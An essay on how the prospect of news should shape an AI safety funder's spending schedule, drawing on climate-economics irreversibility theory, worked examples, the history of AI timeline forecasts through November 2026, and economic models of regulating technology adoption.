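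In the last problem, a firm has to order machines before it gets news about prices but can hire workers afterwards. The prospect of news reduces the order if workers can easily replace machines, but may increase it if they can't. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that ordering more machines is the flexible choice in the second case, because it lets the firm vary its output over a wider range. Similarly, if new AI safety researchers are of little use without experienced managers, a funder who expects news might keep options open by spending more on training managers today instead of holding the money, so that either programme could grow quickly later.

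### How sharply returns diminish

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked when the prospect of better science should make a society consume less of something possibly toxic, such as fossil fuel, in the first of two periods. The damage depends on total consumption over both periods, and scientists will learn more about how bad it is before the second.

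Their answer uses two measures of how the benefit u bends. Absolute risk aversion, A = −u″/u′, is how fast the value of an extra unit falls, in proportion to its size. Prudence, P = −u‴/u″, is how fast that decline slows down, and it determines how much people save when their future becomes riskier. Better science lowers early consumption if

P > 2A

and raises it if P is less than 2A. For √x, prudence is 3 times risk aversion. For log x it is exactly twice, and for −1/x it is 1.5 times. The condition therefore gives the same answers as the crash-or-slow example.

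Gollier and colleagues also describe two opposing effects of better information. Society can expect to be better off later, so it has less need to hold back now. But it will react more strongly to what it learns, which makes its future less predictable and gives it a reason to be careful. The first effect depends on A and the second on P.

In simulations of the model with a square-root benefit, going from no information to the best signal tested cut early consumption from 10 to 4. When society also could not remove any of the pollution later, early consumption fell below 2. With relative risk aversion of 2, information raised early consumption as long as pollution was removable. When pollution was not removable, a little more information sometimes lowered early consumption and sometimes raised it.

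The theorem is about how fast to use up a limited stock, whatever the stock is. In climate policy the stock is the atmosphere's capacity to absorb emissions, while for a safety funder it is money. Under square-root returns, the same mathematics therefore supports cutting emissions today and postponing grants, because both preserve the stock. People who borrow the precautionary principle from environmental policy to argue for early safety spending should check which stock they want to preserve.

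The condition works for any risk only if u belongs to a family that includes power functions, the logarithm and a few related functions. For any other smooth u with steadily diminishing returns, it works when the risk is small or when there are only two possible levels of damage. Otherwise, Gollier and colleagues proved, better information lowers early consumption in some situations and raises it in others.

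Narain and colleagues replied that such conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so holding back can still be right when they are not met. The two groups are partly answering different questions. Gollier and colleagues wanted a rule for every risk and every improvement in information, but a funder faces one particular risk and can calculate the answer for it.

Narain and colleagues also looked at why expecting news sometimes lowers savings. In the usual formula, a person who dislikes risk also dislikes uneven spending over time, so they ran simulations in which the two could vary separately. Expecting news lowered savings only when people were unwilling to accept less in one period in exchange for more in another. This held however much they disliked risk. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2005), in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, gave the same explanation.

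For a safety funder, then, whether later work can make up for missing early work matters much more than the funder's temperament. Economists' estimates of people's relative risk aversion range from 0.1 to 100, according to Gollier and colleagues, but those estimates describe how people feel about their own consumption, not how quickly returns to safety research diminish.

Narain and colleagues regarded poor substitution between periods as a special case, since economists usually add up an investment's benefits over time. It is less of a special case in AI safety, where a crash programme in the last year before arrival may be unable to make up for a lack of trained staff or working relationships with AI companies. If much of safety work is like that, the −1/x row may describe it better than the exponents Cook and Corlouer chose.

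### Spent money and lost time

In the all-or-nothing case, only spending is irreversible, but in climate policy waiting is too, as the OECD chapter pointed out. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck 2006) explains that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is biased towards adopting a policy when it ignores the irreversibility of spending, and against adopting it when it ignores the irreversibility of waiting. Greater uncertainty and faster learning make both problems bigger, so neither is enough to determine whether to act or wait.

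Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analysed two opposing effects of expecting to learn more. Someone who expects to learn more may want to emit less now, in case the damage turns out to be severe, or to invest less in pollution control, in case the equipment turns out to be unnecessary. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming satisfies neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem can't determine whether expecting to learn should raise or lower emissions now. Gollier and colleagues recount that in some cases the prospect of learning called for higher emissions today.

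Saphores and Carr found that the amount of uncertainty also matters. In their model of whether to invest in reducing a pollutant that accumulates, there is no simple rule when uncertainty about the environment is small, but society should cut emissions at once when it is large enough. This contradicts the common assumption that more uncertainty always favours waiting.

A safety funder must likewise weigh spent money against lost time. We can add lost time to the crash-or-slow example by assuming that AI might arrive before the funder can use the reserve. With square-root returns and a 30 percent chance of this, the best share to spend in the first stage is 80 percent without news and 67 percent with perfect news. If the reserve were certain to be usable, the shares would be 67 and 50 percent.

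Expecting news therefore lowers spending by 13 points even when the funder might run out of time. But a funder who expects perfect news and has a 30 percent chance of being too late should spend almost exactly as much now as one who expects no news and is sure to be in time. People who favor waiting to learn more and people who favor hurrying because time is short can both be right about the direction of their own effect, but they need to compare the sizes of the two effects to set a budget.

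The climate literature also shows that a seemingly minor modelling choice can decide the answer. Several well-known studies found that learning made little difference to how much to cut emissions now, and people used the results to support modest cuts. Gollier and colleagues point out that many such models assumed logarithmic utility, which by itself removes the effect of learning unless later choices are constrained. A safety funder who assumes logarithmic returns has likewise assumed that expected news is irrelevant to today's budget. That assumption may be reasonable, but a model built on it can't provide evidence that news doesn't matter.

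The policy lesson that carries over best is to make early action easier to reverse. *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, a 1996 paper on greenhouse gases, found that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it leaves more flexibility. A funder can similarly pay for the first year of a project and decide later whether to renew. This loses less time than waiting and commits less money than a five-year grant, but it works poorly for projects that can't hire good people without a longer funding commitment.

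The analogy with climate policy fails when AI arrives, because a safety funder who has prepared too little may have no later period in which to catch up. A government that has emitted too much can still make deeper cuts later, and in many climate models the damage builds up gradually.

### Why an S-shaped success curve fits neither case

All three kinds of returns in the crash-or-slow table diminish steadily. Cook and Corlouer's S-shaped success curve does not. If preparedness S is treated as though it were money, relative risk aversion along their curve is

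lS(2Q − 1),

where Q is the chance of success and l sets how steep the curve is. For a curve that gives a 2 percent chance of success with no preparation at all, this is zero when the chance of success is 50 percent, about 1 at 61 percent and about 5 at 90 percent. Below 50 percent it is negative, because each extra unit achieves more than the last. A single curve therefore runs through all three rows of the table and beyond them.

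Whether expecting news raises or lowers spending now can then depend on the funder's budget. In the extreme case, each later programme fails completely if it gets less than 0.6 and gains nothing from more than that. Success in the programme that turns out to matter is worth 0.7. Early spending still achieves √x. The table compares funders with budgets of 1 and 2.

| Budget | Best spending now, no news | Best spending now, perfect news |
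| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 (100%) | 0.4 (40%) |
| 2 | 0.8 (40%) | 1.4 (70%) |

The poorer funder can't afford both programmes. Without news, saving 0.6 gives them only an even chance of having picked the right one, so spending everything now is better. If news is coming, they can be sure of picking the right one, which makes saving worthwhile. The richer funder can afford both programmes and, without news, should save enough for both. If news is coming, they need to save for only one, so they can spend the other 0.6 now. Expecting news therefore lowers the poorer funder's spending now, because it makes their reserve more productive, and raises the richer funder's, because they need a smaller reserve.

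Planning for the news is much more valuable here than it was with smooth returns. A poorer funder who sets today's budget as though no news were coming spends everything, has nothing left to redirect, and does only as well as the best planner would with 31 percent less money. A richer funder who makes the same mistake saves enough for two programmes but needs only one, and does only as well as the best planner would with 30 percent less. The equivalent loss under smooth returns was about 3 percent. In reality, the richer funder would probably find some use for the leftover money, which would reduce the loss.

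Economists have treated cases like this as oddities. Xavier Freixas and Jean-Jacques Laffont built one in 1984 by giving later benefits a wavy shape, so that the planner's total payoff could have more than one peak. In it, expecting better news led the planner to keep fewer options open. Narain and colleagues changed the shape slightly, and the usual result returned even though the payoff still had more than one peak. They thought such payoffs were unlikely to matter in practice. But Pindyck describes environmental damage that is barely noticeable until pollution passes an unknown threshold and then becomes severe, and Cook and Corlouer build their model around an S-curve. Funders who agree with them can't rely on a theorem to determine whether expecting news should raise or lower spending now, so they have to calculate it.

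Cook and Corlouer's results depend on wealth in a similar way, even without news. When they gave the funder ten times as much money, the best plan was to spend at a much higher rate and head straight for the steep part of the curve. A funder with a tenth of the money did better by saving to reach it later. They also found that expecting a fire alarm raised spending today, which suggests that expected news does not always favour saving.

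The threshold example assumes that the funder knows how much money a programme needs. Suppose instead that the funder is very unsure, and the requirement could be anything from 0.006 to 6, with each doubling in that range equally likely to contain it. Cotton-Barratt also used a thousandfold range, for the difficulty of AI safety. With this much uncertainty, the chance of success rises smoothly with the logarithm of the money, and expecting to learn which programme will matter doesn't change how much to spend now. The poorer funder should spend 82 percent now and the richer one 87 percent either way.

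## How beliefs about AI arrival update, and what better forecasts are worth

The funders in these examples knew how reliable their news would be, but real funders have to estimate it. Their best guide is how much AI forecasts have changed so far and whether those changes made sense.

Suppose a funder thinks two models of AI progress are equally likely. The yearly hazard rate is 20 percent in the fast model and 5 percent in the slow one, so the expected hazard is 12.5 percent. Three years then pass without arrival. The chance of that was 0.8³, or 51.2 percent, under the fast model and 0.95³, or 85.7 percent, under the slow one. The weight on the fast model should therefore fall to

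0.512 / (0.512 + 0.857) = 37 percent,

and the expected hazard to 10.6 percent.

Next, someone publishes a report showing that AI is speeding up AI research. The funder judges that such a report is four times as likely under the fast model as under the slow one. The odds on the fast model were 0.6 to 1. Multiplying them by four gives 2.4 to 1, or a weight of about 70 percent.

| | Weight on the fast model | Expected hazard | Median remaining wait |
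| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 50% | 12.5% | 6.0 years |
| After three quiet years | 37% | 10.6% | 7.4 years |
| After the report | 70% | 15.6% | 4.4 years |

A quiet year multiplies the odds on the fast model by 0.84, so this one report outweighs eight quiet years. Only the report is a reason to change the schedule, because the original schedule already allowed for the quiet years.

People often disagree about how strongly the same evidence favours one model over another. Someone who thought the report was only 1.5 times as likely under the fast model, rather than four times, would move from 37 to 47 percent. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes such a disagreement between Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued for multi-decade timelines. Erdil thinks AI benchmark scores are a weaker guide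 to progress towards human-level AI, so the same rise in scores should change Erdil's forecast less than Lifland's.

A funder can also easily count the same evidence twice. If a second report appears and the funder multiplies the odds by four again, the weight on the fast model rises to 91 percent. That is correct if the second report has its own data, but if it only repeats the first report's data, the weight should stay at 70 percent. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many people revised their timelines in November 2026 in response to a single report by METR. A funder who saw five of them do so had evidence from only one report, along with five opinions about how to interpret it.

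Finally, both models may be wrong. Suppose the report had only a 4 percent chance of appearing under the fast model and a 1 percent chance under the slow one. The ratio is still four, so the weight on the fast model again rises to 70 percent. But if the funder had initially put 5 percent on a third model, under which the report had an even chance of appearing, the weight on that model would rise to 55 percent. The AI Futures Project was in a similar position in November, when METR's findings implied a speed-up that was very unlikely under the project's own model. Lifland and colleagues looked for what was wrong with their model but reached no firm conclusion.

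### Two tests of sound updating

The first test is whether a forecaster's expected future belief equals their present one. Suppose the report has an 80 percent chance of appearing under the fast model and a 20 percent chance under the slow one. After the three quiet years, the funder puts 37 percent weight on the fast model, so they should give the report a 42 percent chance of appearing. If it appears, the weight on the fast model rises to 70 percent, and if it doesn't, the weight falls to 13 percent. The average of these two figures, weighted by the chance of each outcome, equals the funder's present 37 percent.

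Someone who expects their belief to rise on average should therefore raise it now, and change any spending that depends on it. Suppose a funder gives a 30 percent chance to arrival by 2029. They are 80 percent sure that next year's evidence will move them to 50 percent, and otherwise they expect to drop to 20 percent. The weighted average is 44 percent, so that should be their estimate today.

Mowshowitz thought many people who revised their timelines in November had failed this test. Anthropic and OpenAI had already said a lot about how fast they were progressing internally. Mowshowitz asked, "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?"

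The test works for probabilities but not for medians, which forecasters usually publish. In the two-model example, the median arrival date moves from year 6 to about year 10.4 after three quiet years, even though the funder has made no mistake. The probability of arrival by year 6 passes the test. It starts at 50 percent, with a 32 percent chance of rising to 100 because AI arrives in the first three years, and a 68 percent chance of falling to 27. Until AI arrives, time alone can only move a median later, so a forecaster whose median stays at the same date for years has usually been receiving evidence that AI is closer.

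The second test concerns how much beliefs move. In 2021 the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed that, for a sound forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, movement is the sum of the squared changes in p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50 percent and zero once the answer is known.

The proof takes two lines. Let q be the belief after some news. By the first test, the average of q is p, so the expected squared movement is

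E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p².

The expected reduction in uncertainty is

p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = E[q²] − p²,

because p and the average of q cancel. In the example, a funder waiting to see whether the report appears should expect a movement of 0.081. Their uncertainty falls on average from 0.234 to 0.153, which is also 0.081.

No uncertainty remains once the question has an answer, so the expected total movement, measured as the sum of squared changes in belief, is p(1 − p) for a starting belief p, which is at most 0.25. For a question that starts at 50 percent, this equals an average of 25 moves of ten points, or about six moves of twenty points. A forecaster who moves more than this on average, over many questions, is overreacting, and one who moves less is underreacting.

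Swings on one question prove little, since evidence sometimes does point one way and then the other. Still, a belief that goes from 50 percent to 25 and back has used up half of the 0.25 without getting closer to an answer. A sound forecaster at 25 percent has at most a one-half chance of ever returning to 50. A funder who acts on many such reversals will keep hiring people for one timeline and letting them go for another.

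### How the forecasts have moved

One of Metaculus' two long-running questions about general AI, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asks about a system that can pass a short list of tests. In early 2020 the median answer was about 2051. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* later reported that it had moved up to January 2026. The median was December 2026 by December 2024 and June 2028 by June 2026. About a month later, it was September 2027. A crowd median comes with no stated reason, so nobody can say for certain what evidence caused these changes.

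Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets a harder standard that includes robotics. Its median moved from April 2030 in February 2025 to November 2030 in mid-2026, although the evidence probably pointed towards earlier arrival. In February 2025, the forecasters gave a 25 percent chance to arrival before October 2026, and by July 2026 most of that period had passed with no arrival. Removing those dates and changing nothing else would have moved the median to roughly 2033, so something else must have moved it at least two years earlier. Part of this may reflect a change in who was answering, because the number of forecasters grew from about 1,500 to 1,900.

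The AI Futures Project explains why its forecasts have changed. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Lifland's and Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecasts for the arrival of AGI, defined as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *AI 2027*, a scenario the project published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo's median was perhaps 2070 in 2018, 2030 by late 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021 and moved to 2050 the next year because AI had done far better than expected on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. After that, the two medians moved both earlier and later.

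| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's AGI median | Lifland's AGI median | Main reasons given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winter 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 | Lifland: an early forecasting model, and good AI scores on research engineering tasks |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo: an argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work. Lifland: a newer model |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: a conversation with Greenblatt. Lifland: corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools slowed programmers down |
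| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: events running behind *AI 2027*. Lifland: early results from another new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model, with personal adjustments |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier | Faster progress in AI coding |

The summer 2025 row shows that fast progress can be a reason to expect AI later, because news should move a forecast only by the amount it differs from what the forecaster expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) looked at METR's measure of the length of software tasks AI can complete. That length had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 210 days historically, so progress was roughly 50 percent faster than usual. But Greenblatt had seen good arguments that progress in 2025 might be much faster still, with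 AI handling eight-hour tasks by August, and this had not happened.

In April 2026, after faster progress than they had expected, Kokotajlo and Lifland cut their estimates of the doubling time on METR's measure from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder from completing three-year tasks to completing one-year tasks. Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of an Automated Coder moved from early 2032 to mid 2030.

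By August, the project had a simpler method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Lifland and colleagues assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one was doubling every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. With the 3.5-month doubling time implied by surveys of Anthropic's employees, the same calculation gives November 2027, half a year earlier.

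In Lifland and colleagues' August forecasts, Kokotajlo's median arrival date for the Automated Coder was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030, both about half a year earlier than in April. Lifland's 80 percent range ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so his median alone was a very incomplete summary of his forecast.

Kokotajlo became more confident because three methods, based on uplift, revenue and the length of coding tasks, gave similar dates. The methods use different data, but the same person chose the inputs for all three, and the project acknowledged that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the three forecasts were independent.

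In August, the project also decided that all its forecasts would assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible. Before that, its members had been inconsistent about whether to allow for a deliberate slowdown. A funder can't use the new figures directly as a timeline. If the forecast gives a 70 percent chance of arrival by some date without a slowdown, and the funder thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a slowdown long enough to delay arrival past that date, the funder's own probability should be 56 percent.

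### The revisions of November 2026

*前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR spent 11 weeks on the Anthropic study behind the November changes, examining internal data and interviewing employees. METR used an internal score that combines many tests and had been rising by about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from about 15. It estimated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

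METR concluded that growth in training compute could not explain the change, but removed the supporting evidence from the public version. It guessed that by October 2026 about 80 percent of the extra speed came from AI. Eighty percent of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, which matches the factor of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues calculated. METR's other estimates give factors from 1.1, which is almost no speed-up, to 2.5.

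Lifland and colleagues then estimated when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027, depending on how they handled uncertainty about the inputs. Extending employees' reports of how much AI sped up their work gave mid 2028. The median was February 2027 when they kept only the runs of their full model that matched a speed-up of 1.7 in November. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

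Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and worried that some people were overreacting. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is speeding up research and could create a runaway loop.

Not everyone expects AI so soon. Mowshowitz noted that there are many sceptics, and Erdil's multi-decade timelines imply a much longer wait.

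AI researchers' forecasts vary widely with the milestone they are asked about. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that, between two surveys a year apart, the median for machines that outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, while the median for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Changing the wording of a question can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years without any new evidence, which is about as much as the first median moved.

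### Were the errors predictable?

Forecasters who keep making the same mistake fail the first test, and a funder should correct for that mistake now. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, did worst. AI researchers did better but still underestimated progress. In a December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

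Todd made the same mistake in 2025, predicting that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. AI reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

Many of Todd's errors in the same direction had a single cause, which makes them less damning than separate mistakes would be. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd often forecast a value halfway between the faster trend and the old one. That is reasonable if both are equally likely, but it produces an error in the same direction on every test that follows the faster trend. Todd's other mistake was easier to avoid. On the usual S-shaped curve, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is about as big a step as one from 10 to 20, but Todd treated it more like a step from 10 to 12.

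A funder can't assume that the next error will also be to underestimate the speed of AI progress. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and did better afterwards. Only AI company leaders had generally been too optimistic, and not by much. Todd found that what they expected in six months typically took six to eighteen months. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment yet, so the errors about AI's abilities did not extend to every kind of forecast.

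Kokotajlo and Lifland spent most of 2025 moving their AGI dates later and most of 2026 moving them earlier. They may have overreacted, or the evidence may have changed direction. The second test can't show which from their median dates alone. It would need the probability each of them gave to AGI arriving by a fixed date, at every revision and on many questions.

### What a revision is worth

In 2022 Cook used the model built with Corlouer to estimate how much a funder would gain from better forecasts. The study considers two timelines. In the short one, the median arrival date for AGI is 2027, and the middle half of the probability lies between 2025 and 2030. In the medium one, the median is 2039, and the middle half lies between 2030 and 2060. The funder gives credence p to the short timeline and solves for the schedule S_p best for the mixture.

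Now the funder thinks harder and changes their credence to p′. Cook measures the gain as

U(S_p′ | p′) − U(S_p | p′),

where U is the chance of success after discounting. Both schedules are judged by the new belief, since that is the better-informed one. In the medium-difficulty case, the results for the two extreme schedules are:

| Schedule | Success if the short timeline is right | Success if the medium timeline is right |
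| --- | --- | --- |
| Best for the short timeline | 0.213 | 0.127 |
| Best for the medium timeline | 0.178 | 0.172 |

A funder who switches from being certain of the medium timeline to being certain of the short one raises their chance of success from 0.178 to 0.213, a gain of 20 percent. Switching from short to medium raises it from 0.127 to 0.172, a gain of 35 percent. (The study's summary gives these gains as 40 and 20 percent, but the figures here come from its calculations.) In Cook and Corlouer's second model, where the funder builds up people and skills instead of money, the corresponding gains are a little under 20 percent and a little over 45 percent.

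In the main model, then, wrongly expecting AI soon does more damage than wrongly expecting it late. Cook's funder controls all the money there will ever be, so it can't replace money spent too early. The main argument for spending early seems to conflict with this result, but it assumes that new donors will appear if AI is late.

These gains apply to a funder who was certain and completely wrong. One who starts out unsure has less to gain. A funder who gives each timeline a 50 percent chance would average 0.175 by following the medium schedule. If they learned at the outset which timeline was right, they would average 0.1925, or 10 percent more. The best schedule they could follow without that knowledge does at least as well as the medium one, so the true gain is at most 10 percent. For other starting credences, the same calculation never gives more than about 11 percent. In Cook and Corlouer's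 baseline case, a gain that size is worth about as much as starting with a quarter more money, and only a perfect forecast could provide it.

A less reliable forecast is worth less. If the evenly split funder can choose only between the two schedules in the table, a forecast that is right 80 percent of the time raises their chance of success by about 5 percent. A forecast that is right less than 56 percent of the time is worth nothing, because they would follow the medium schedule regardless of the forecast.

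### When to respond

Cook also found that changing one's credence by less than ten percentage points brings little or no gain, and that even moving from 40 to 60 percent brings very little. The reason is the same as in the three-stage example, where the loss from a slightly wrong schedule grew roughly with the square of the error. If the gain in Cook's study followed that pattern exactly, with a full reversal bringing 35 percent, a ten-point change would bring about 0.35 percent and a fifty-point change about 9 percent.

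This favours responding only to large changes. Rewriting a budget takes time and unsettles the people whose salaries depend on it, and for a small change that disruption will probably outweigh the gain. But the funder should measure the change from the credence behind their current schedule, not from last month's credence. Three moves of eight points in the same direction add up to 24, and by the square rule, responding to the total is worth nine times as much as responding to any one of them.

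In the main model, a small rise in credence can sometimes shift the best schedule sharply towards early spending, probably because the success curve is S-shaped. Near such a point, the two schedules are about equally good, so a funder doesn't need to worry much about which side of it they are on.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends deciding in advance which observations should lead to a review of plans. Its examples are AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. Thresholds like these would stop a funder from reacting to every new forecast, but they also have to include evidence against fast timelines, or the funder will only revise toward earlier arrival.

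Cook's figures depend on guesses about the model's inputs, and Cook expected the gains to be smaller in a version that allowed for more uncertainty. The gains were largest when the problem was hard and the funder was wrongly confident in a short timeline. They were smallest when the problem was easy, probably because an easy problem goes fairly well under almost any schedule. Better forecasts were also of limited use in 2022 because the AI safety community was spending so little that it should have spent more whichever timeline was right.

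The study also values a revision only after it has happened, by comparing keeping the old schedule with recomputing it. Cook did not solve for a feedback policy. In the comparison, the funder spends nothing before changing their mind. In practice, a funder who switches to the medium timeline after following the short schedule for three years has already spent much of what the new schedule would have saved, so switching will probably gain them less than 35 percent.

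To plan for revisions, a funder needs to estimate their size. Kokotajlo's forecasts moved by about half a year or more three times in 2026, so it is reasonable to expect more changes of that size in the next year. The first test rules out expecting them to go in a particular direction.

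## Whether information comes from waiting or from doing the work

Most of the news that changed forecasts in 2026 reached funders regardless of how they used their money. A foundation that made no grants all year could still read about METR's findings in November. But it would not have learned whether its favourite method for supervising AI systems works, because that requires somebody to build and test the method.

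Much of the disagreement between people who hold back and people who spend early comes from whether they expect to learn more by waiting or by doing the work. If information arrives with time alone, a funder loses little by holding money in reserve and can use it better later. But if it comes only from doing the work, a funder who waits a year will be just as uncertain and have a year less to prepare.

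The economics paper *Investments of Uncertain Cost* makes the same distinction for large projects. A firm may not know how much time, effort and material a project needs, which it can learn only by doing the work. It may also not know the future prices of labour and materials, which change whether or not it builds. These two kinds of uncertainty about cost have very different effects on the decision to invest.

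The programme that costs 100 and is equally likely to be worth 180 or 60 shows why. If time reveals which, waiting nets 40 on average, as long as the opportunity survives. Now suppose the funder can find out only by spending the first 20. The best plan is to pay the 20 and then pay the other 80 only if the programme is worth 180, which nets

−20 + ½ × (180 − 80) = 30.

Committing the full 100 at once would net 20, and the funder would learn nothing by waiting. Even if the same news came free with time, waiting would be better than starting this first stage only if the opportunity had more than a 75 percent chance of surviving, assuming that starting work keeps the opportunity open. The threshold was 50 percent when the alternative to waiting was an all-or-nothing commitment.

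Work that brings information can be worth starting even when committing to the whole programme would lose money on average. Suppose the programme costs 100 and is equally likely to be worth 140 or 40. Committing the full 100 at the start would lose 10 on average. Spending the first 20 to learn the value, and the remaining 80 only if it is 140, would gain 10 on average.

### Adopting AI slowly to learn about harm

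Several economists have asked how fast society should adopt AI when it may turn out to be harmful. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which every sector can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. A disaster may reveal that the new technology is harmful. Society will then want to switch back, but some of the sectors that adopted it will be unable to.

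In this model, people learn about the danger only by watching time pass. If μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, and λ is the yearly rate at which it would strike if so, then before any disaster

μ′ = −λμ(1 − μ).

In their numerical example, μ starts at 20 percent, and if a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By this formula, μ falls to 8.4 percent after 20 years without a disaster and to 3.3 percent after 40. The best plan is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where it could do least damage, then spread it, slowly at first and faster later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent. Faster growth slows adoption because a more capable technology also does more damage, and because a short delay matters less when the benefits grow quickly.

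Society could write down this whole path at the start, because all it learns before a disaster is that none has happened yet. A funder doesn't need a new schedule after quiet years for the same reason. The path is therefore a fixed schedule with an instruction to pull back if a disaster happens.

Acemoglu and Lensman assumed "mostly for simplicity" that the speed of learning does not depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology. Joshua Gans assumed that it does in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). His model has two periods, and if AI is harmful, the chance of noticing the harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI. (Gans is a different economist from Li Gan, who simulated how AI labs divide their computing power.)

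Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 4. The chance of harm is 25 percent, and the second period counts 90 percent as much as the first. Adoption then breaks even on average in the first period, so the best amount of adoption depends only on its effect on the second. The table applies Gans's model to these numbers.

| | Harm shows only through use | Harm shows with time alone |
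| --- | --- | --- |
| Society can reverse adoption | Adopt fully | Any amount does equally well |
| Society can't reverse adoption | Adopt halfway | Adopt nothing yet |

If a share x of the economy adopts AI, the chance of noticing harm is proportional to x, but a warning can protect only the remaining share, 1 − x. The product x(1 − x) is largest when x is one half, which gives the halfway answer.

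When society can reverse adoption, it can be right to accept an expected loss to learn. At a 35 percent chance of harm, full adoption loses 0.4 on average in the first period, but knowing whether to continue is worth 0.585, so full adoption is still the best choice.

### A speed limit that adapts to news

People learn about a technology both by using it and by waiting, since some side effects appear only after years. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning. In each period, a developer decides how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. A larger scale increases the gain if the technology is beneficial and the harm if it is harmful. The developer knows at least as much as the regulator but is less cautious, perhaps because it would capture much of the gain or bear little of the harm. The regulator doesn't know what the developer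 will learn or exactly how incautious it is.

The regulator first works out how it would scale the technology if it were in control and had only its own information. The answer is a feedback policy, which might allow one doubling this year and another next year if tests go well, but none if they go badly. The regulator then turns this policy into a cap. The developer pays no tax below the cap and may never exceed it.

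No other rule gives a better guarantee than the cap. The developer might turn out to know nothing that the regulator doesn't. In that case the best the regulator can do is control the technology itself, so no rule can guarantee more than that. The cap guarantees at least as much in every other case. If the developer goes right up to the cap, the regulator gets the path it would have chosen. If the developer stays below the cap, it has a reason for caution, and a regulator with the same information would have wanted to hold back too, so on average staying below can only help.

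The cap has to be a hard limit because the developer may have reasons to go faster. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), describes a danger it calls "weak optimism". Suppose the regulator would continue only if the probability of harm were below 10 percent, while the developer would continue at anything below 20 percent. Each stretch without a disaster reassures the developer just enough to keep its estimate slightly under 20 percent, so it scales the technology all the way up, although a regulator with the same evidence would have stopped. Without a hard limit, a little learning can lead to a worse result than no learning.

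### Committing to a rule or deciding afresh

A regulator may later regret announcing a rule. Economists call a rule *time-consistent* if the planner would still want to follow it when free to choose again. For a single funder who maximizes the average result over arrival dates, the best plan is always time-consistent. It can stop being so when other people act on what they expect the planner to do.

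Suppose a funder splits the 180-or-60 programme into two grants of 50 and, hoping to make the team more careful, warns that it will pay the second only if the programme turns out to be worth 180. If the programme turns out to be worth 60, finishing it costs only 50 more, so the funder will still want to pay. A team that foresees this won't take the warning seriously. If the first grant were 20, finishing would cost another 80, and the funder would not want to pay that for a programme worth 60.

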